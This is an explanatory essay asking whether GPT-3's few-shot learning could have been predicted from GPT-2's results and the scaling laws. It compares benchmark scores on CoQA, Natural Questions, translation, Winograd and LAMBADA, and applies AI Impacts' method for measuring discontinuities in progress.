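# GPT-3's few-shot learning: predicted by earlier trends or a surprise?

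## What GPT-3 was and how few-shot prompting works

GPT-3 is a language model, a neural network that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. The AI company OpenAI presented it in May 2020 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). It had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. That made it over a hundred times larger than its predecessor, GPT-2, and about ten times larger than any earlier language model that used all its parameters at once. In few-shot prompting, the method the paper's title refers to, a user types a few worked examples of a task and then a new case for the model to complete. For example, a user could type three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word, and GPT-3 would often continue with the right French one. OpenAI had not trained it separately for translation,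 trivia questions, arithmetic or unscrambling words, but it could do all of these to some degree.

### Tokens, loss and parameters

Before a language model processes a text, software splits the text into tokens. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. GPT-2 used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*), and GPT-3 split text the same way. Given the text so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer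 text.

The same probabilities give a measure of how good the model is. At each position in a real text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss at one position = −ln p(correct next token)

In the toy example, the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, if the next word is "all", and −ln 0.08, or about 2.53, if it is "that". A lower loss is better, and a model that put all its probability on the right token every time would have a loss of zero. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text that the model was not trained on, and "the loss" of a model normally means that average.

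Training is the process of lowering the loss. The training program runs the model on a batch of text, computes which direction to adjust each parameter to reduce the loss, makes those small adjustments, and moves on to the next batch. People don't have to label the text, because the correct answer is the next token. Almost any text can therefore be used for training, so OpenAI could use hundreds of billions of tokens.

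A text predictor can do other language tasks because people can write most of them as a text with its end missing. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, followed by "A:". A good predictor should put a high probability on "Charles" as the next token, and on "Darwin" after that. Nothing in the model is specific to questions or reviews, so the same model can also be used to classify a film review. One can write out the review, add "The sentiment is", and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative".

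### The same design at a larger size

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The GPT-3 paper followed fifteen months later, on 28 May 2020. The table compares the largest model of each generation, using figures from Radford and colleagues and Brown and colleagues.

| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
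| Layers | 48 | 96 |
| Context window | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Training data | WebText: 40 GB of text from about 8 million web documents | 300 billion tokens from filtered Common Crawl, an enlarged WebText, two collections of books and English Wikipedia |
| Architecture | Transformer | The same, with sparse attention in alternate layers |
| Sizes in the series | Four, from 117 million parameters | Eight, from 125 million parameters |

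The context window is the longest stretch of text the model can take into account at once. GPT-2 and GPT-3 are both transformers, a network design that passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention combines the information at each token with information from the tokens before it. In GPT-2, attention can reach every earlier token in the window. GPT-3 alternates layers of this kind with sparse attention layers, which cover only a band of nearby tokens and so need less computation. Brown and colleagues took this idea from an earlier design, the Sparse Transformer, and write that GPT-3 otherwise uses the same model and architecture as GPT-2.

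The training data changed more than the architecture did. For WebText, Radford and colleagues had collected pages linked from Reddit posts that had received at least three points of approval from other users. Brown and colleagues filtered 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, down to 570 gigabytes and combined it with other sources. The filtered Common Crawl text held about four fifths of the available tokens but supplied only 60% of the training mix, so the model was trained on less than half of it, while it went through Wikipedia about 3.4 times. GPT-3 can fairly be described as GPT-2 with far more parameters and more varied training text, but no new component for learning from examples. Training it took several thousand petaflop/s-days of compute, compared with tens for GPT-2 (one petaflop/s-day is about 8.64 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations).

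The 175-billion-parameter model was the largest of eight. The others had 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion and 13 billion parameters. All eight trained on 300 billion tokens, so differences in their scores come mainly from size, though settings such as the learning rate had to vary with it. Because each test yields scores at eight sizes, one can ask whether GPT-3's abilities grew steadily or appeared suddenly. Up to 13 billion parameters, each model is less than three times as large as the one before it, but the last step, to 175 billion, is a factor of more than thirteen. A score that jumps at that step may have risen gradually through sizes that OpenAI never trained.

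### From fine-tuning to prompting

In 2019 the standard way to make a language model do a particular task was fine-tuning. A team would take a model already trained on general text, collect thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of the task, and train the model further on them. This changes the model's parameters and produces a separate, specialised copy for each task, such as translation or classifying reviews. Fine-tuned models held most of the records on standard tests, but Brown and colleagues saw several problems with the method. Every new task needs a new dataset, which is hard to collect for many tasks, such as critiquing a short story. A large model can also pick up accidental regularities in a narrow dataset, in which case its test score overstates how well it does the underlying task. People, in contrast, usually need only an instruction or a couple of examples.

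The alternative is to leave the parameters alone and put everything into the prompt, the text that the model then continues. Lapata, in *Scaling, Prompting and Few-Shot Learning*, a lecture at the University of Edinburgh, sets out a single translation task in each form. With a zero-shot prompt, the model gets an instruction and no examples:

```
Translate English to French:
cheese =>
```

A one-shot prompt adds one worked example:

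```
Translate English to French:
sea otter => loutre de mer
cheese =>
```

A few-shot prompt has several:

```
Translate English to French:
sea otter => loutre de mer
peppermint => menthe poivrée
plush giraffe => girafe en peluche
cheese =>
```

In all three cases the right continuation is "fromage". Fine-tuning could use the same word pairs, but the training program would run the model on the sea otter line, adjust its parameters, then do the same with the peppermint line and the rest of the dataset. Testing on "cheese" would come after training, with no examples in the prompt, and the parameter changes would remain. The examples in a few-shot prompt don't change the parameters and affect only the computation on that prompt. If the next user types "cheese =>" on its own, the earlier examples have no effect on the output.

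Brown and colleagues usually gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 examples, which is how many fit into 2,048 tokens. For each test question, they drew the examples at random from the task's training set and separated them with line breaks. For multiple-choice tasks, they compared the probabilities the model gave each possible answer, usually after correcting for length. For free-text answers, they let the model generate the text. More examples usually helped but not always, so where the data allowed it, they tried several numbers of examples on a separate set of questions and used the best one for the final test. The few-shot scores therefore reflect some tuning by people, even though the model had no further training.

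Zero-shot prompting is the most convenient setting and the hardest, partly because instructions can be vague. Brown and colleagues give the example of a request for a table of world records for the 200-metre dash, where even a person might not know what to include. They treated one-shot prompting as a separate setting because it resembles the way people often explain a task to each other.

One of their tests, LAMBADA, shows what examples in a prompt can contribute. The model must supply the missing last word of a passage. Nothing in the ordinary format indicates that exactly one word should follow, so a language model gives some probability to grammatical continuations that do not end the sentence. Brown and colleagues rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises and put several solved ones in the prompt. GPT-3's accuracy was 76.2% zero-shot in the ordinary format, 72.5% with one solved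 exercise, and 86.4% with several. The few-shot prompt lowered the accuracy of the smallest of the eight models by almost 20 percentage points. The examples helped only a model that could use them, and here they conveyed the form of the answer at least as much as its content.

### What "in-context learning" leaves open

Brown and colleagues call this in-context learning. They define it as using the prompt as "a form of task specification" for a model that has already been trained. The model receives an instruction, some examples, or both, and completes further cases of the task by predicting what comes next. Brown and colleagues describe two nested loops. In the outer loop, training on general text gradually builds a broad set of skills and pattern-recognition abilities into the model's parameters. In the inner loop, which runs within a single prompt, the model uses those abilities to adapt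 to the task. The new terms were meant partly to distinguish prompts with examples from prompts without them, because the older term "zero-shot transfer" had covered both.

In-context "learning" means that the prompt improves the model's performance, whether or not the model learns anything new. In a footnote, Brown and colleagues say that their terms should "remain agnostic" on whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one that it saw in training. Jurafsky and Martin also use the word broadly, for any improvement in performance that involves no update to the parameters. On either usage, a model would count as learning in context even if it only recognised "English word, arrow, French word" as a familiar kind of list and then translated as well as it always could.

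### From GPT-2 to the NeurIPS prize

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it reported that the model could do some reading comprehension, translation and summarising without fine-tuning, though much less well than specialised systems. The company expected these results to improve with more computing power and data. It withheld the full model, citing the risk of misuse, and at first released only a much smaller version. In May 2019 it published the 345-million-parameter version and shared the two larger ones with selected partners, so few outsiders could try prompts on the full model in those first months.

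In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a language model's loss falls smoothly and predictably as the model, its data and its training compute grow. Their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, about the size of GPT-2. Several of them, including Kaplan, also helped build GPT-3, and the GPT-3 paper appeared four months later.

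On 11 June 2020, two weeks after the paper appeared, OpenAI (2020) opened a private test of an API, an interface that let approved outside developers send text to models of the GPT-3 family and get a continuation back. OpenAI told users that they could "program" this commercial product by showing it a few examples, a method the paper had used as a test condition. It also offered further training on a customer's own data.

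In December the paper won one of three best-paper awards at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. The prize committee called the paper's finding "a very surprising result" (NeurIPS, 2020). The committee was partly looking for surprise, since its criteria included whether a paper was "creative and unexpected", but its judgement is still hard to reconcile with the curve that Kaplan and colleagues had published in January. Brown and colleagues had extended that curve by two further orders of magnitude in training compute and found "only a slight (if any) departure" from it. A reader of Kaplan and colleagues could therefore have predicted GPT-3's loss fairly closely.

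## What it means for a capability to be predicted

Most people who were impressed by GPT-3 were impressed by something other than its loss. When one person calls the model predictable and another calls it a surprise, they may be talking about different things, and there are at least four they could mean.

Someone could try to predict a language model's loss, or its average score over a collection of benchmarks (standard tests). Brown and colleagues plotted such an average for 42 tests scored by accuracy, and warned that it was not "a rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself". A different choice of tests would give a different average. Someone could also try to predict the score on a single named task, which may stay flat while the average rises. Finally, they could try to predict whether few-shot prompting would become practical enough that people would use it instead of collecting a dataset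 and fine-tuning. That depends partly on scores, but also on price, how often the model fails, and which tasks people think to try.

A forecast of the loss does not yield the other three without further assumptions. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged in January 2020 that it was still unknown whether a falling loss would improve performance on language tasks, and that a smooth curve could hide large qualitative changes. They compared the curve to economic growth, which is smooth in aggregate but does not reveal the particular technologies behind it. Brown and colleagues also worried that a model might lower its loss merely by fitting accidental details of its training text, a possibility that only tests on actual tasks could rule out.

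### A reader on 27 May 2020

Suppose a careful reader has the GPT-2 paper and the scaling-law paper on the day before GPT-3's publication. This reader doesn't know that GPT-3 exists, so every prediction they make is conditional on someone training a transformer with a hundred times GPT-2's parameters on a few hundred billion tokens. Neither paper forecasts that anyone will pay for such a training run. The largest comparable model at the time had 17 billion parameters.

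The reader could then write, "Its loss will be close to the curve." According to Kaplan and colleagues' fit, using 100 times as much training compute efficiently lowers the loss by about 21%. They saw no sign of the trend bending at the upper end of their data, but they had no theory of why it held, and they wrote that without one it was hard to know when to trust the trend. They also calculated that their formulas contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten. GPT-3's training compute, several thousand petaflop/s-days, falls inside that range. The reader could therefore be fairly confident about the loss but had reason to keep some doubt.

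The reader could also safely predict that GPT-3 would do better than GPT-2 on most language tasks, as long as the prediction included no number. Radford and colleagues had reported that larger models did better across their tasks. Kaplan and colleagues had found that as a model's loss fell on the kind of text it was trained on, its loss also fell on other kinds, such as books and Wikipedia. Neither paper has a formula that converts loss into accuracy, so the reader would know very little about the size of the improvement.

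Predicting GPT-3's score on a particular task would have been close to guesswork. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, GPT-2 got 4.1% right, 5.3 times as many as the smallest model in its series. A model of 175 billion parameters should get about 10% if the score rises by a fixed number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters, but nearly 90% if the score is multiplied by a fixed factor each time. Radford and colleagues described the gains across their tasks as "log-linear", which most naturally means a fixed number of points. GPT-3 got 29.9% with examples in the prompt. Its training data also matters here, because it included Wikipedia, which Radford and colleagues had removed from GPT-2's. There was even less evidence for predicting scores on other tasks, such as arithmetic, which neither of the earlier papers tests.

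The last sentence would be, "People will get useful work out of it by putting a few examples in the prompt." The reader had some grounds for this. Radford and colleagues had already put example pairs in GPT-2's prompts for translation and question answering, and an appendix to the scaling-law paper suggests that larger models need less preceding text to pick up a pattern. But Radford and colleagues judged GPT-2's performance without fine-tuning "still far from use-able" in practice. Neither paper compares prompts with no examples, one example and many examples at several model sizes, so the reader had no trend to extrapolate. The reader could have listed useful few-shot prompting as a possibility, but the two papers gave no good way to estimate its probability.

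### What a trend implies and what people expect

A trend can imply a result without anyone forecasting it. To forecast it, someone has to know the trend, believe it will continue, and think to ask about that particular case. The writer Gwern Branwen knew the scaling papers and was still surprised. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay he began in 2020 and has updated since, he recalls that the results of several other large models had made him think the curves were starting to bend. He had expected that by 100 billion parameters, further scaling might be hard to justify. He writes that OpenAI had forecast the continued gains, but he calls GPT-3's ability to pick up tasks from examples "unpredicted".

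Earlier in 2020, Brown and colleagues report, other researchers had drawn a more pessimistic conclusion from LAMBADA, the test of supplying a passage's last word. A doubling of model size between two record-holding systems had raised accuracy by only 1.5%, and they argued that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". GPT-3 then beat the record by 8 percentage points without examples and by 18 with them. Anyone extrapolating from the recent LAMBADA results would have been surprised, and someone extrapolating from the loss curve less so. Whether GPT-3 was a surprise therefore depends on whose expectations are meant and which trend they were based on.

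Branwen also complains that the standard benchmarks largely failed to capture what struck him about GPT-3. He writes that its LAMBADA score would not lead a reader to expect its jokes and creative writing. The few-shot results might have suggested them, but only to a reader who already thought that learning from examples was important. Someone could have forecast every number in the paper correctly without foreseeing what people would do with the model.

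### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, has a way of putting a number on a jump. It measures a discontinuity by how many years early a result arrived, compared with the date at which the earlier trend would have reached it. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the calculation, which for a steady trend is:

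discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ previous yearly progress − years since the last value

Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the calculation is the same but uses logarithms. AI Impacts calls a jump of at least ten years substantial and one of at least a hundred years large. It calls a discontinuity "robust" if a researcher judges that the new point clearly departs from an established trend. If the earlier data were sparse or noisy, a point far from the line shouldn't be very surprising.

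AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated a month before GPT-3 appeared, applied this to 38 trends. It reports that 20 of them had at least one substantial discontinuity, and that ten events produced large and robust ones. Because the group chose most of the trends for looking likely to contain jumps, these figures are closer to an upper bound than to a typical rate.

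The result depends heavily on what one measures. Nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate in energy released per unit weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear evidence of progress in energy per dollar. The result also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was roughly 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which steepens faster. For GPT-3, the equivalent choices include whether to measure loss or accuracy, and whether to compare it only with GPT-2 or with every large language model of 2019 and early 2020.

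The size of the jump also depends on whether the trend is plotted against time or training compute. AI Impacts uses time. If the trend is plotted against compute, GPT-3's loss lies almost on the earlier line and there is hardly any jump to measure. The same loss could be well ahead of schedule when plotted against time, because OpenAI may have bought several years' worth of the usual growth in compute at once. These results can both be true, since a trend over time reflects how quickly someone decided to spend the money as well as what a given amount of compute achieves.

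The ten-year threshold is very hard to meet in a fast-moving field. If the compute behind the largest models had been doubling every year, and one company then increased it a hundredfold in a single year, that would be about 6.6 years of progress in one. AI Impacts would not report this, because the discontinuity would be only 5.6 years. To reach ten years, the company would have to increase its compute about two thousandfold. A change can therefore feel very abrupt to people working in the field without being a ten-year discontinuity.

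The method can't determine whether few-shot prompting itself was a discontinuity, because AI Impacts requires at least two earlier data points to measure a jump. GPT-2 and its smaller versions came out in one paper, so they provide four sizes but only one date. Any claim that the arrival of usable few-shot prompting was or wasn't a discontinuity must therefore have some other basis.

Whether a result was a jump is also separate from whether it was important, so GPT-3 could have been exactly on trend and still have changed how people use language models. AI Impacts found that penicillin caused no discontinuity of ten years or more in American deaths from syphilis. AlexNet, the neural network whose win in a 2012 image-recognition contest drew many researchers to deep learning, didn't cause one in that contest's error rates either, although the earlier trend covered only two years. Unimportant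 measures can also contain jumps. AI Impacts excludes measures contrived to contain one, such as the rate of seltzer deliveries to a researcher's street after her household found a cheaper shop.

### What OpenAI's researchers expected

The most useful evidence of what the researchers expected comes from before they had GPT-3's results. In the GPT-2 paper of February 2019, Radford and colleagues offered the "speculation" that a language model with enough capacity would begin to infer and perform tasks demonstrated in ordinary text, because doing so would help it predict that text. Five of the six researchers later worked on GPT-3. GPT-2's results gave the idea some support, but they described its ability to translate as surprising, since they had deliberately filtered out web pages in other languages.

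By January 2020 the group was more confident about scale. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that their results "strongly suggest that larger models will continue to perform better". They also worked on GPT-3, and were either about to build it or already building it when they wrote this. The same paper leaves open how far a lower loss would help with actual tasks.

In the introduction to the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues call it "plausible" that in-context learning would improve strongly with scale, and they present GPT-3 as a test of this hypothesis. They concede that in-context learning had so far done much worse than fine-tuning and needed "substantial improvement" to be practical. But they point out that the largest transformer language models had grown from 100 million to 17 billion parameters, with improvements at every step, and that loss tracks performance on many tasks. They expect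 in-context learning to benefit too because it requires a model to store many skills in its parameters.

The word "plausible" indicates a direction, but no probability or size of effect. Brown and colleagues also published the introduction together with the results, so it can't show how confident they were before training. The design of the study does fit their account, since they say they trained eight sizes partly to test whether task scores would improve as smoothly as the loss. The largest model was so expensive that they could not afford to train it again when they discovered that a bug had left some test questions in the training data. OpenAI must have expected a good return on a run that expensive, though a lower loss and better results after fine-tuning might have been enough to justify it.

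Later accounts emphasise the scaling laws. Kaplan said in a 2023 interview that this work helped inspire GPT-3, according to a summary in CEOInterviews' *Jared Kaplan*. In August 2020 Tom Brown gave his first public talk on GPT-3, in which CEOInterviews says he outlined the scaling laws behind its improved performance. Both accounts fit what the researchers wrote in January 2020. But a reason to try something is weaker than a forecast of the result, and the two are easy to confuse once the attempt has succeeded. The description of Lightcone Podcast's *Anthropic Co-founder* (2025), an interview with Brown, mentions "the discovery of scaling laws that changed everything", but nobody could have known the laws would have that effect when Kaplan and colleagues published them. The papers of 2019 and January 2020 are better evidence of what OpenAI's researchers expected, and neither contains a figure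 for how well few-shot prompting would work.

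## What GPT-2's results implied

Radford and colleagues tested four sizes of the same design, with 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1.5 billion parameters. They gave no figure for any larger model, but a reader can try to extrapolate from the four scores. GPT-3 is about 113 times as large as GPT-2, the largest of the four, or just under seven doublings.

"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners," the GPT-2 paper, claims in its abstract that performance improves log-linearly with model size across tasks, meaning that each doubling of parameters adds a fixed number of points. It later describes the results more cautiously as "much noisier across tasks" than earlier measurements of how neural networks improve with size. The largest model was also still underfitting its training text. It did about as well on new text as on text it had trained on, and its loss on new text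 was still falling with more training. A larger model or a longer run would probably lower the loss further, which was a reason to expect progress that didn't depend on any particular task.

### Four tasks without fine-tuning

CoQA tests reading comprehension with conversations in which one person asks questions about a document and another answers them. GPT-2 received the document, the conversation so far and the marker "A:", and its continuation counted as the answer. It scored 55 on F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. This matched or beat three of four baseline systems, even though those systems were trained on more than 127,000 examples. People score 89, and the best fine-tuned system was close to that. Radford and colleagues inspected GPT-2's answers and found that it often relied on shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with a name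 from the document.

GPT-2 answered only 4.1% of Natural Questions correctly, but its probabilities indicated which answers to trust. It got 63.1% right on the 1% of questions where it was most confident. The smallest model couldn't beat 1.0%, the score for always giving the most common answer to each type of question. The questions are also hard for people. Radford tried 100 and got 17 right, by a slightly generous count.

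The translation scores use BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's words and phrases match those of a human translation. From English to French, GPT-2 scored 5, slightly worse than replacing each word using an automatically built dictionary. From French to English it scored 11.5, which beat some earlier systems trained without translated sentence pairs but was far below the best such system's 33.5. GPT-2's training text contained only about 10 megabytes of French, roughly 500 times less than was usual in research on such systems.

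Radford and colleagues prompted GPT-2 to summarize news articles by adding "TL;DR:" after each one. The abbreviation means "too long; didn't read", and people often write it before a summary. They had GPT-2 generate 100 tokens and kept the first three sentences. On ROUGE, which measures overlap with a human summary, the average score was 21.4. Three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0, and the article's first three sentences scored 31.6. The summaries also got details wrong, such as how many cars were in a crash. But removing "TL;DR:" from the prompt lowered the average score by 6.4 points, to 15.0.

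Radford and colleagues plotted the scores on these four tasks against model size, and a reader could conclude that a larger model would do better on them. The evidence was weaker for other tasks, because there is no trend to extrapolate if every model in a series scores at chance. The researchers wrote that GPT-2 was undoubtedly no better than random on many practical tasks, and that even on question answering and translation, models beat trivial baselines only once they had enough capacity.

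### Few-shot prompts before the name

GPT-2's translation prompt had this form, although the number of pairs here is only illustrative:

```
[English sentence] = [French sentence]
[English sentence] = [French sentence]
[English sentence] =
```

The first sentence GPT-2 generated after the last equals sign counted as its translation. For Natural Questions, the prompt likewise began with pairs of questions and answers, so that the model could infer that its answers should be short. In the GPT-3 paper's terminology, both are few-shot prompts. Radford and colleagues called them zero-shot because the model's parameters did not change. Even the CoQA prompt contained something like examples, since the earlier turns of a conversation include questions with their answers.

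Brown and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their use of in-context learning as similar to GPT-2's and their own contribution as a systematic comparison of different settings. Still, the examples in GPT-2's prompts were easy to overlook. Just after GPT-3 appeared, nostalgebraist (2020), a pseudonymous blogger who had written a lot about GPT-2, said that the GPT-2 paper used zero examples. That is true of the summarisation prompt but not of the other two.

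Radford and colleagues gave readers little reason to pay attention to the examples in GPT-2's prompts. They didn't report how GPT-2 scored on translation or question answering without the examples, or whether more would have helped. They tested removing part of the prompt only for summaries. They next planned to fine-tune GPT-2 on two standard collections of language tasks. So prompting with examples was already in use in February 2019, but nobody had measured how much it contributed, and its users didn't single it out as something that would grow with scale.

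### The same tests on GPT-3

The table compares the GPT-2 scores reported by Radford and colleagues with the GPT-3 scores reported by Brown and colleagues. The last row gives scores on the Winograd Schema Challenge, 273 sentences in which the model must decide what an ambiguous pronoun refers to.

| Test | GPT-2 | GPT-3 zero-shot | GPT-3 one-shot | GPT-3 few-shot | Examples in GPT-2's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
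| CoQA (F1) | 55 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | Only earlier turns of the same conversation |
| Natural Questions (% correct) | 4.1 | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | Question-answer pairs |
| French to English (BLEU) | 11.5 | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 | Sentence pairs |
| English to French (BLEU) | 5 | 25.2 | 28.3 | 32.6 | Sentence pairs |
| Winograd (% correct) | 70.7 | 88.3 | 89.7 | 88.6 | None |

For translation and Natural Questions, GPT-2's scores should be compared with GPT-3's few-shot scores. Radford and colleagues called their method zero-shot, but GPT-2 had examples in its prompt for both tasks. On Natural Questions, GPT-2 scored 4.1% and GPT-3 scored 29.9%. On translation, they scored 11.5 and 39.2 BLEU. Crediting model size with the rise from 4.1% to GPT-3's zero-shot score of 14.6%, and few-shot prompting with the rest, wrongly treats the examples as new to GPT-3.

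The corrected comparison makes GPT-3 look less predictable on Natural Questions. It scored 29.9%, about three times the 10% expected from a log-linear extension of GPT-2's scores. The Wikipedia text in its training data may have helped, since Brown and colleagues note that these questions tend to ask for very fine-grained knowledge from Wikipedia.

The change in data matters even more for translation. Radford and colleagues had tried to remove everything that wasn't in English from GPT-2's training text. Brown and colleagues deliberately let in more languages because a larger model had room for them, and about 7% of the words in GPT-3's training text were not English. A forecaster who extended GPT-2's translation curve would have been predicting the score of a very large model trained on almost no French. OpenAI never trained such a model, so nobody knows whether that forecast would have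 been right. The scoring may also differ. Brown and colleagues chose their BLEU settings to match other research on translation without sentence pairs. Such settings can change a score by a few points, but they could hardly account for a 27-point difference.

CoQA shows the opposite pattern to translation. GPT-3 scored 26.5 points higher than GPT-2 without any solved examples from other conversations, and adding those examples raised its score by only 3.5 more. The earlier turns of each conversation probably already made the format clear. Here too, the method of generating answers changed. GPT-2 always took the most probable next token, while Brown and colleagues generated GPT-3's free-text answers with a search that kept the four best partial answers at each step. CoQA also came out after WebText's cut-off date, so its questions could not have been in GPT-2's training data, but the dates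 don't rule this out for GPT-3, whose web text runs to 2019.

The Winograd comparison is the cleanest of the five because Brown and colleagues used the same sentences and scoring method as for GPT-2. GPT-3 scored almost 18 points higher, and examples in the prompt made no clear difference. Brown and colleagues found some of the sentences in GPT-3's training data, but judged that this had little effect on the score. They included no standard summarisation test, so GPT-2's "TL;DR:" curve can't be compared with a GPT-3 score.

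A commenter on nostalgebraist's post saw GPT-3 as confirming the GPT-2 paper's prediction that scaling up the same architecture would bring more impressive and more general abilities. Asked by another commenter what he would have predicted, nostalgebraist answered that GPT-2's plot of scores against size would have suggested similar scaling for GPT-3, with fine-tuned models still well ahead on most tasks. Both remarks came after the results were out, and neither includes a number. They are reasonable about the direction of change, but the plot would not have led anyone to predict GPT-3's score of 29.9% on Natural Questions.

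### LAMBADA from 46% to 86%

LAMBADA allows a more exact check, because other companies published scores for models between GPT-2 and GPT-3 in size. In its passages, a person needs at least 50 tokens of context to guess the last word. Nvidia trained GPT-2-style models of up to 8.3 billion parameters in *Megatron-LM* (2019), and Microsoft introduced a model with 17 billion in *Turing-NLG* (2020). Turing-NLG's exact score comes from *bigger is better*, a DeepLearning.AI news item.

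| Model | Parameters | LAMBADA accuracy | Stop-word filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 series | 117 million | 45.99% | Yes |
| | 345 million | 55.48% | Yes |
| | 762 million | 60.12% | Yes |
| | 1.5 billion | 63.24% | Yes |
| GPT-2, without the filter | 1.5 billion | 52.66% | No |
| Megatron-LM series | 355 million | 45.18% | No |
| | 2.5 billion | 61.73% | No |
| | 8.3 billion | 66.51% | No |
| Turing-NLG | 17 billion | 67.98% | No |
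| GPT-3, zero-shot | 175 billion | 76.2% | None reported |
| GPT-3, few-shot | 175 billion | 86.4% | None reported |

Most of GPT-2's errors were words that could continue the passage but couldn't end it, so Radford and colleagues added the stop-word filter, which bans common words of this kind. It raised the largest model's accuracy from 52.66% to 63.24%, and the other three scores in the series presumably include the filter too. Microsoft notes in a footnote that neither Megatron-LM nor Turing-NLG used it.

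The simplest forecast for GPT-3 starts from the two most recent results. Microsoft trained Turing-NLG on the same type of data as Megatron-LM and for the same number of steps, so the main difference between them is size. Going from 8.3 to 17 billion parameters is about one doubling, and it brought 1.5 points. From 17 to 175 billion is another 3.4 doublings:

67.98 + 3.4 × 1.47 ≈ 73%

GPT-3 scored 76.2% zero-shot, about three points above this forecast. The miss isn't large, and a slope based on one pair of models is an unreliable basis for a forecast. Accuracy rose by 2.3 points per doubling of parameters from Megatron-LM's 2.5-billion-parameter model to Turing-NLG, which gives a forecast of 75.6%. It rose by 2.8 points per doubling from 2.5 to 8.3 billion parameters, which gives 77%. GPT-3 gained 2.4 points per doubling over Turing-NLG, so its zero-shot score falls within the range that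 the earlier models implied. Some of that gain may not come from size, because GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, against about 157 billion for the other two models, and its training mix included two collections of books.

The log-linear rule fits LAMBADA poorly. Within GPT-2's series, the gain from each doubling in model size fell from about 6 points to 4, then 3. Extending a straight line through the smallest and largest models, without allowing for this slowdown, gives a forecast of 95% for a model of GPT-3's size. Extending only the last step gives 84%. Both forecasts are for accuracy with the filter on, so they are not comparable with GPT-3's 76.2%.

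The formula that AI Impacts uses for discontinuities can also convert the same results into years of earlier progress, but the number of years depends on where the earlier trend starts. Turing-NLG came out in February 2020, and GPT-3 followed about three and a half months later.

| Start of the earlier trend, up to Turing-NLG | Points gained per year | GPT-3 zero-shot | GPT-3 few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
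| GPT-2 with the filter, February 2019 | 4.7 | 1.4 years ahead | 3.6 years ahead |
| GPT-2 without the filter, February 2019 | 15.3 | 0.2 years ahead | 0.9 years ahead |
| Megatron-LM, September 2019 | 3.5 | 2.0 years ahead | 4.9 years ahead |

The second row is the fairest for the zero-shot score because it compares only models without the filter, and by that measure GPT-3 was only about three months early. None of the figures comes near the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity. But they all rest on a year of history or less, and a longer history would probably make GPT-3 stand out even less. Before GPT-2, the best score for a language model on LAMBADA was 19%, in 2018, according to Radford and colleagues. GPT-2 added almost 34 points to that without the filter, a much bigger jump than GPT-3's.

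### What the solved exercises did

GPT-3's few-shot score is harder to place on the trend because the prompts that added examples also used a fill-in-the-blank format. In the ordinary format, one of the GPT-3 paper's illustrations would end "Alice went to visit her friend", and the model could reasonably continue with "in", as in "in hospital". In the few-shot format, Brown and colleagues put a blank at the end of the sentence, followed by a full stop, an arrow and the answer, "Bob". The full stop makes it clear that the missing word ends the sentence, and the solved examples show that the answer should be a single word.

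The stop-word filter was meant to solve the same problem, and the gains are nearly identical. The filter raised GPT-2's accuracy by 10.6 points, and the solved exercises raised GPT-3's by 10.2. GPT-3 leads by 23.5 points when neither model has help, and by 23.2 when GPT-2 has the filter and GPT-3 has the exercises. The match may be partly luck, since no one has reported GPT-3's score with a filter. But it suggests that much of the few-shot gain on LAMBADA came from telling the model what kind of word to supply, which the filter had already done for GPT-2. If so, GPT-3's 86.4% should be compared with the forecasts from GPT-2's filtered scores. It lies between the 84% forecast from the last step and the 95% forecast from the straight line.

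An earlier model might also have benefited from solved examples. When Brown and colleagues included them in the prompt, even the 2.7-billion-parameter model in the GPT-3 series beat Turing-NLG, which is six times as large but was tested without them. The 18-point gain over the previous record therefore reflects both a larger model and a better prompt.

The new format also has a drawback, which is probably why it lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points. A passage that breaks off before its last word is ordinary text, and training prepares even a small model to continue it. A blank followed by an arrow is much less common, and the model has to infer from the examples that the word after the arrow belongs in the blank. If it can't, it loses the familiar format without any benefit. All eight models scored lower with one solved exercise than with none, and Brown and colleagues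 suggest that every model needs several examples to recognise the pattern. The ability to use this format did grow with size, and the filter comparison can't explain that part of the result.

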